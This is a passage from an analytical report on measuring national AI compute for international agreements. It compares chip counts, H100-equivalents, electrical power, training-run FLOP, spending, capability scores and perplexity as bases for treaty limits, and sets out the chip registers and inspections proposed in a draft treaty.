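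The American share varies much less. Epoch AI has put it at about 75 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 and 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022. An error of a million H100-equivalents would change the American total by about 7 per cent but could nearly double the Chinese ownership figure. Published totals are therefore good enough to show that the United States has several times as much compute as China, but not whether China stayed within a limit of, say, 2 million H100-equivalents.

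### Planned chips and working chips

A 2025 ranking of countries gave the United Arab Emirates 23 million H100-equivalents, apparently from about 188,000 chips. For that to be right, each chip would have to equal about 122 H100s. A B300, among the fastest chips on sale that year, equals about 2.5, so 188,000 of them would equal only 470,000 H100s. The ranking's figure for the UAE was also higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025.

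The total in H100-equivalents almost certainly includes data centres that didn't exist yet. It most likely comes from Epoch AI's public data on clusters, which include planned sites as well as working ones. The number of chips may cover only sites with a reported chip count, while the total also includes planned sites for which only a size or power supply is listed.

But plans alone don't easily explain the figure. At the ratio of compute to power in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, 23 million H100-equivalents would need about 25 gigawatts. Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi cluster that OpenAI will help operate, is a one-gigawatt project on a campus planned for five. Whoever calculated the total must have assumed that future chips would be much more efficient, counted some plans more than once, or got the units wrong.

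The Federal Reserve uses the same kind of data more carefully. It charts existing and planned clusters separately, and includes undated planned clusters in the total for 2030. It leaves China out of the chart of plans because there is too little information about Chinese projects. A ranking that combined existing and planned clusters would favour countries that announce their plans over countries that keep them quiet, regardless of what either had built.

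Counting the chips planned for a data centre can greatly overstate how many it has, even when the project is real. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 Blackwell chips, a quarter of the planned number, were installed there by September 2025, and the project still hadn't reached 400,000 in April 2026.

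Companies own some chips that they can't yet switch on. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 781,000 were in operation. No customer's total included Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion, or about 30 per cent of its recent quarterly sales.

A register could list chips in operation separately from chips that owners had received but not installed. It would be better to leave out planned chips, because inspectors can't count them and a government can announce as many as it likes. The CFE Treaty similarly left out unfinished tanks.

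### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. Its organisers also add up the number of machines and their combined speed for each country, so countries can be compared. Operators take part voluntarily by running a standard program called Linpack, which solves a very large set of equations, and submitting the result.

The list has some advantages over the totals for AI chips. Every machine runs the same test at the same 64-bit precision, so the results can be added without converting units. The scores are measured speeds, so planned machines can't be counted. The organisers have also kept the old lists, so anyone can follow a country's total over more than three decades.

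But the test suits scientific computing more than AI. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 6.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at 64 bits, while the list's leader in 2025, El Capitan, scored about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Several AI companies had clusters large enough to compete with it but have mostly stayed off the list. Running the test takes chips away from paying work, and competitors could learn from the result how much computing power a company has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the UK, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in traditional supercomputing, have only marginal roles in AI supercomputers.

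Countries can also stop taking part. China had more than 200 of the 500 machines on the list in 2019, more than any other country, but fewer than 50 by mid-2025. Its operators had largely stopped submitting new machines as the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese supercomputing. Two of the fastest Chinese machines, which foreign experts knew about by 2021, never appeared. China's total on the list fell while its real computing power was growing.

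## Which AI quantities can be summed into national totals?

A government could report at least twelve AI quantities, from chips to the scores of its best models. The table shows whether each meets the five counting conditions. For condition 3, it covers only whether an item belongs to one state under an agreed attribution rule, because no quantity could meet the military half of that condition where soldiers and civilians share computers. The results apply to quarterly reports, because hardly anything in AI changes slowly enough for yearly ones.

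| Quantity | 1. Distinct items | 2. Common unit | 3. One state | 4. Slow change | 5. More means more | Suitable national figure, and what it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, listed by type | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Sum for each type: the hardware a country has |
| Capacity at a stated precision | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Sum: the arithmetic its chips could do at full speed |
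| Power of AI data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Sum: the size of its data centres |
| Electricity used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Sum: roughly how heavily it used them |
| Chips received per year | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Sum for each type: how fast its stock is growing |
| Data centres above a stated size | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | List: where its compute is concentrated |
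| Chip-hours by class of user | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Sum for each class: who used the chips |
| Training runs above a threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | List and maximum, with total FLOP: how much large-scale training it did |
| Spending | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Sum of one kind of spending: financial effort |
| Models | No | No | No | No | No | List: what its developers have made |
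| Running copies | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | None |
| Capability scores | No | No | Partly | No | No | Maximum: how good its best model is |

### Chips, deliveries and data centres

A list of chips by type comes closest to the tank count. Every H100 is the same as every other, and the list remains useful even if people later change the unit for comparing types. It only partly meets condition 5, because better algorithms let the same chips do more.

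Computing capacity is the number of chips of each type in the same list, multiplied by that type's speed and added up. This gives one total for different chips, but someone must first choose how to convert them. Even "H100-equivalent" has more than one meaning, since Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds while Scher and colleagues use TPP. A government with 100,000 B300s could declare either 250,000 or 380,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which definition it used.

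A draft treaty would require states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days. At the world's growth rate of 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, a stock of compute grows by 25 to 34 per cent in 90 days, so a quarterly total is still a rough guide when the next one arrives. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, which would help readers correct the last register.

A year's chip deliveries are a better guide to a country's total stock than a year's tank deliveries, because much more of the stock is new. If compute grows *G*-fold a year and owners scrap very little, the past year's deliveries make up 1 − 1/*G* of the total. That is 60 to 70 per cent at current rates, and two years' deliveries make up 84 to 91 per cent. The main problem is re-exports, because chips that pass through Malaysia on their way to China count twice unless Malaysia subtracts them from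 its total.

Large data centres are easy to count but vary widely in size. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large ones were operating or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s. That averages nearly 200,000 each, but a site half that size and one five times that size would each count as one. The sites account for roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, so counting them also leaves out most of it.

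It can also be unclear what counts as one data centre. The draft treaty treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between servers that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Two distant sites become one cluster when their owner connects them with a faster cable, so the count falls just as the owner becomes able to train larger models. Listing each site's size and links avoids this problem.

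### What electrical power shows

Power is probably the best quantity for outside observers to measure. A megawatt is the same everywhere, so the power of two data centres can be added exactly. Large sites need substations and transmission lines, which are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues compare these sites' power demand to that of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, and suggest inspecting smelters to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre. They also consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it more readily. But they expect this data to help only with clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

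OpenAI's figures show how much a power total can leave out. The company has disclosed the power of its computing fleet at the end of three successive years, and Epoch AI has estimated the fleet's computing capacity on the same dates.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 |
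| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

OpenAI's electrical power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. Each gigawatt supported 1.8 times as much compute at the end as at the start, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A treaty that capped OpenAI's gigawatts in 2023 would still have let its compute grow by nearly 80 per cent.

The factor of 1.8 is approximate because a disclosed figure of 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which puts the true factor between about 1.3 and 2.3. Epoch AI also used the power figures to estimate the number of H100-equivalents, so the two columns aren't independent. But based on the power needs of individual chips, a B200 does about 1.8 times as much computing per watt as an H100, which supports the estimate.

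Power can also distort comparisons between countries at a single date. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, but an H20 has only 0.15 times the speed of an H100. A country with only H20s would therefore need almost four times as much power for its chips as a country with only H100s to reach the same number of H100-equivalents. A ranking by power would place countries with inefficient chips too high.

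A declaration would have to specify which measure of power it used. A hundred thousand H100s are rated at 70 megawatts in total, or about 147 megawatts with the rest of the computing equipment. If cooling and electrical losses add 30 per cent, the building uses 191 megawatts. Its grid connection may have a still larger capacity, to leave room for expansion, and the connection is the part most visible in satellite images.

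Even so, power is a good check on a list of chips. Suppose a state declares 500,000 H100s. These should need about 960 megawatts with cooling, but the state's data centres use 1,500 megawatts. The other 540 megawatts could run about 200,000 B200s, enough to double the declared compute, so inspectors would have good reason to ask what was using the power. Inspectors can also use power to calculate an upper limit on compute. A gigawatt used only for B200s and their computing equipment supports about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, though that limit rises when more efficient chips go on sale.

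Electricity use is power multiplied by time. A fleet that drew 1.9 gigawatts all year would use 16.6 terawatt-hours, and one that averaged 70 per cent of that would use 11.7. Electricity use therefore gives some idea of how busy the chips were, which a chip count or power rating does not. It is a rough guide to the work they did, because chips still draw power while they wait for data, and cooling uses more electricity on hot days. Utility records also miss data centres that generate their own power.

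Meters reveal even less about what the work is for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption if a government were trying to hide it. The national total is still useful as a measure of how much a country uses its data centres.

### Chip-hours, training runs and spending

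A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Chip-hours can be summed if the report separates the types of chip, and the total includes rentals that begin and end between two reports. Operators' billing records show how many hours each customer used, so a government could total the hours for groups such as domestic companies, foreign companies and its own agencies. But the records may misidentify a customer's nationality, and they don't show the purpose of the work.

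Scher and Thiergart describe another use for such records, which they call compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

Suppose the limit for a single run is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a data centre has 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, the chips can perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. A prohibited run could use as little as 3.2 per cent of that, so the operator must account for nearly 97 per cent of its chip-hours to rule one out. With 100,000 chips, it must account for 99.7 per cent. A national total accurate to within 5 per cent would be excellent for comparing countries but too imprecise to enforce this limit.

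Training compute can also be summed in FLOP, but the total doesn't show how many runs there were or how large each one was. One run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has the same total as twenty runs of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, though the single large run would probably produce a better model than any of the twenty. If states reported only runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the country with twenty smaller runs would report nothing. The total should therefore come with a list of runs, or at least the size of the largest run.

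States would also need to agree on how to count operations. Scher and colleagues convert operations to their 16-bit equivalent or count them in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher figure, so a developer can't halve its total by training at 8 bits. States would need another rule for whether to count the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. In the INTELLECT-2 run, generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights, so leaving them out would remove 80 per cent of that stage's compute.

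Spending is the easiest quantity to add but one of the hardest to interpret. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of that is rent paid to cloud companies, which use it to buy chips. A total that included both OpenAI's rent and the cloud companies' purchases would count much of the hardware twice.

Counting only spending on chips would avoid this, but prices differ between buyers, and newer chips provide more compute per dollar. A country that pays smugglers twice the normal price gets half as many chips for its money. Spending therefore shows how much a country is willing to commit to AI, but it is a poor substitute for counting what it bought.

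### Warship tonnage and enriched uranium

States have added up unlike things before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total weight of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in each of five navies. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty counted each ship's weight when ready for sea, with its crew and ammunition but without fuel.

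Tonnage measured a ship's size, much as power measures the size of a data centre. A heavier ship could carry more guns and armour, but how well it fought also depended on its design. So besides capping total tonnage, the negotiators limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches, and set a separate total for aircraft carriers. As Scher and colleagues note, the treaty also named the ships that navies had to scrap.

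The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers. Navies responded by building many cruisers close to those limits. A limit on individual training runs would have the same weakness if developers could do any number of runs just below it.

Battleships took years to build, and naval designers were fairly slow to improve what they could do with a ton. Total tonnage could therefore keep its meaning for much longer than total gigawatts, because the same number of gigawatts came to represent 1.8 times as much compute in two years.

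Nuclear inspectors have a conversion formula that resembles H100-equivalents. The standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from the early 1970s, uses a unit called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the formula is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment<sup>2</sup>

where enrichment is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. A tonne of reactor fuel at 4 per cent comes to 1.6 effective kilograms, and 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at 90 per cent comes to 8.1. The fuel weighs 100 times as much and contains more than four times as much uranium-235, but it counts for a fifth as much because it is much further from being usable in a bomb.

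The IAEA uses effective kilograms mainly to decide how much inspection a site needs. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms generally gets at most one routine inspection a year. States still report the actual weight and enrichment of their material, so nobody has to infer them from the converted total. A list of chips by type similarly preserves details that a single total would lose.

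The conversion of uranium into effective kilograms has lasted because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. A fixed conversion from chips to AI capability would soon be wrong, since the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. H100-equivalents are a reliable measure of how much arithmetic chips can do, but they don't measure danger the way effective kilograms roughly do.

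### Why capability scores do not add

Models should be listed rather than summed, because they are easy to copy and have no natural unit. A national total of running copies isn't worth publishing, because it would only combine a chip count with assumptions about the model and its speed. Capability scores shouldn't be summed either, though doing so is more tempting because they are numbers and seem to measure what people care about most.

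A sum of scores doesn't describe anything a country has, as with the two models that each answered 70 questions correctly. The ranking of countries by total score can also depend on where the scale's zero is set, which is a convention, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Suppose country A has two models that score 150 each and country B has three that score 110 each. B leads by 330 to 300. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the gaps between models unchanged, but A now leads by 100 to 30. Chip counts don't have this problem, because a count of zero means that a country has no chips.

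The best score is more useful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Moving the index's zero doesn't change which score is highest, and neither does adding a weak model. But a strong release can raise the maximum overnight, and the top models' scores are often too close to rank reliably. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

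A national maximum also needs a rule for assigning models to countries. Epoch AI's data list Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, although DeepMind's parent company is American. By this rule, Britain had one of the world's best models in November 2025. The listing fairly describes where the developer is based, but it doesn't show that the British government controlled the model or had the chips to run it widely.

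### Could perplexity replace the scores?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that depends less on the choice of test questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The formula is

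perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of ln *p*)

where *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, which developers already use to follow pre-training.

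Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He also published OpenAI's results. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

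Perplexities, like test scores, can't be meaningfully added across models. The formula sums logarithms over the tokens of a text, but adding one model's perplexity of 4 to another's of 5 gives 9, which doesn't measure the performance of either model or of the two together. The only sensible national figure would be the lowest perplexity that any of a country's developers had reached.

Even that would require a common test. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and this alone can change a model's perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's chart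 may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the choice of text also matters. The curve Kaplan published for Anthropic in reply on 4 December used the company's own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his warning that readers could compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). That seems right, though the dataset would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

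Kaplan's main objection is harder to address. Perplexity measures a model after pre-training, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives OpenAI models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4o and the later o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

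Other evidence suggests that the omission is large. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve in capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models do. The 95 per cent range is 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

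Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model is unable to write the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

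Pachocki had acknowledged that loss is hard to compare across developers and leaves out later training. Kaplan still thinks it is worth tracking alongside other measures, such as a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. All of these measures describe particular models or companies, so a government could list them or report the highest, but it couldn't add them up.

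### Monitoring each cluster instead of adding them up

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues hardly uses national totals. It requires states to put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Each state must submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register lists the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction, much as tanks did.

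A register that lists the chips in each building lets inspectors find a particular error. If a state declares 9,000 chips in one building and inspectors find 8,000, they know which entry is wrong. They can't test a declared total of a million H100-equivalents without knowing where to look.

A register also shows how the chips are grouped. A million H100-equivalents could be one cluster or 62,500 clusters of 16, and the draft focuses on how quickly each cluster could do a prohibited training run. The table gives the draft's estimates of these times for H100s running at half their 8-bit peak, and the deadline for registering clusters of each size.

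| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

A missing cluster of 10,000 chips would be only about 0.05 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but it could break the draft's training limit in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

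Rules for individual clusters can also use two units at once. A cluster exceeds the limit if it has either more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. By computing power alone, a cluster would need 107 H20s to exceed the limit. But 14 H20s are enough to exceed it by memory, because each has 96 gigabytes and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. A national total in H100-equivalents would give those 14 chips very little weight, even though they could hold a very large model.

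The limit of 16 H100s would have to fall if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so an equivalent limit would be fewer than two H100s after two years. At the more recent estimate of sixfold, it would be less than half of one. This is partly why they also want to restrict research into better algorithms. A national total would lose its meaning just as fast, but it wouldn't require inspectors to visit more and more small sites.

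An itemised register discloses far more than a total. Rivals would learn what size of model a company could train from the types of chip and the links between them, and what to attack from the locations. Scher and colleagues regard it as an advantage that chips in known facilities are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty, but a government deciding whether to join may see the register as a list of targets.

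States have accepted some of this risk before. The START treaty of 1991 included a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for nuclear weapons. Keeping a register secret would protect companies from their competitors and governments from third countries, but not the United States and China from each other, because the draft relies on both to check compliance.

Military sites would be the hardest to include. An intelligence agency could easily have more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues admit that other states may find this unfair. Limiting inspectors' access would also weaken the checks where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

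The draft requires much more of a state that wants to train a model. Before any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the state must give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. A national total of training FLOP would reveal none of the code or data, but it also couldn't show whether a particular run was allowed.

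Itemised monitoring is worthwhile only if states want to enforce limits on particular clusters or training runs. States that only want to compare their computing power could learn most of what they need from national totals for each type of chip, without telling each other where every cluster is.
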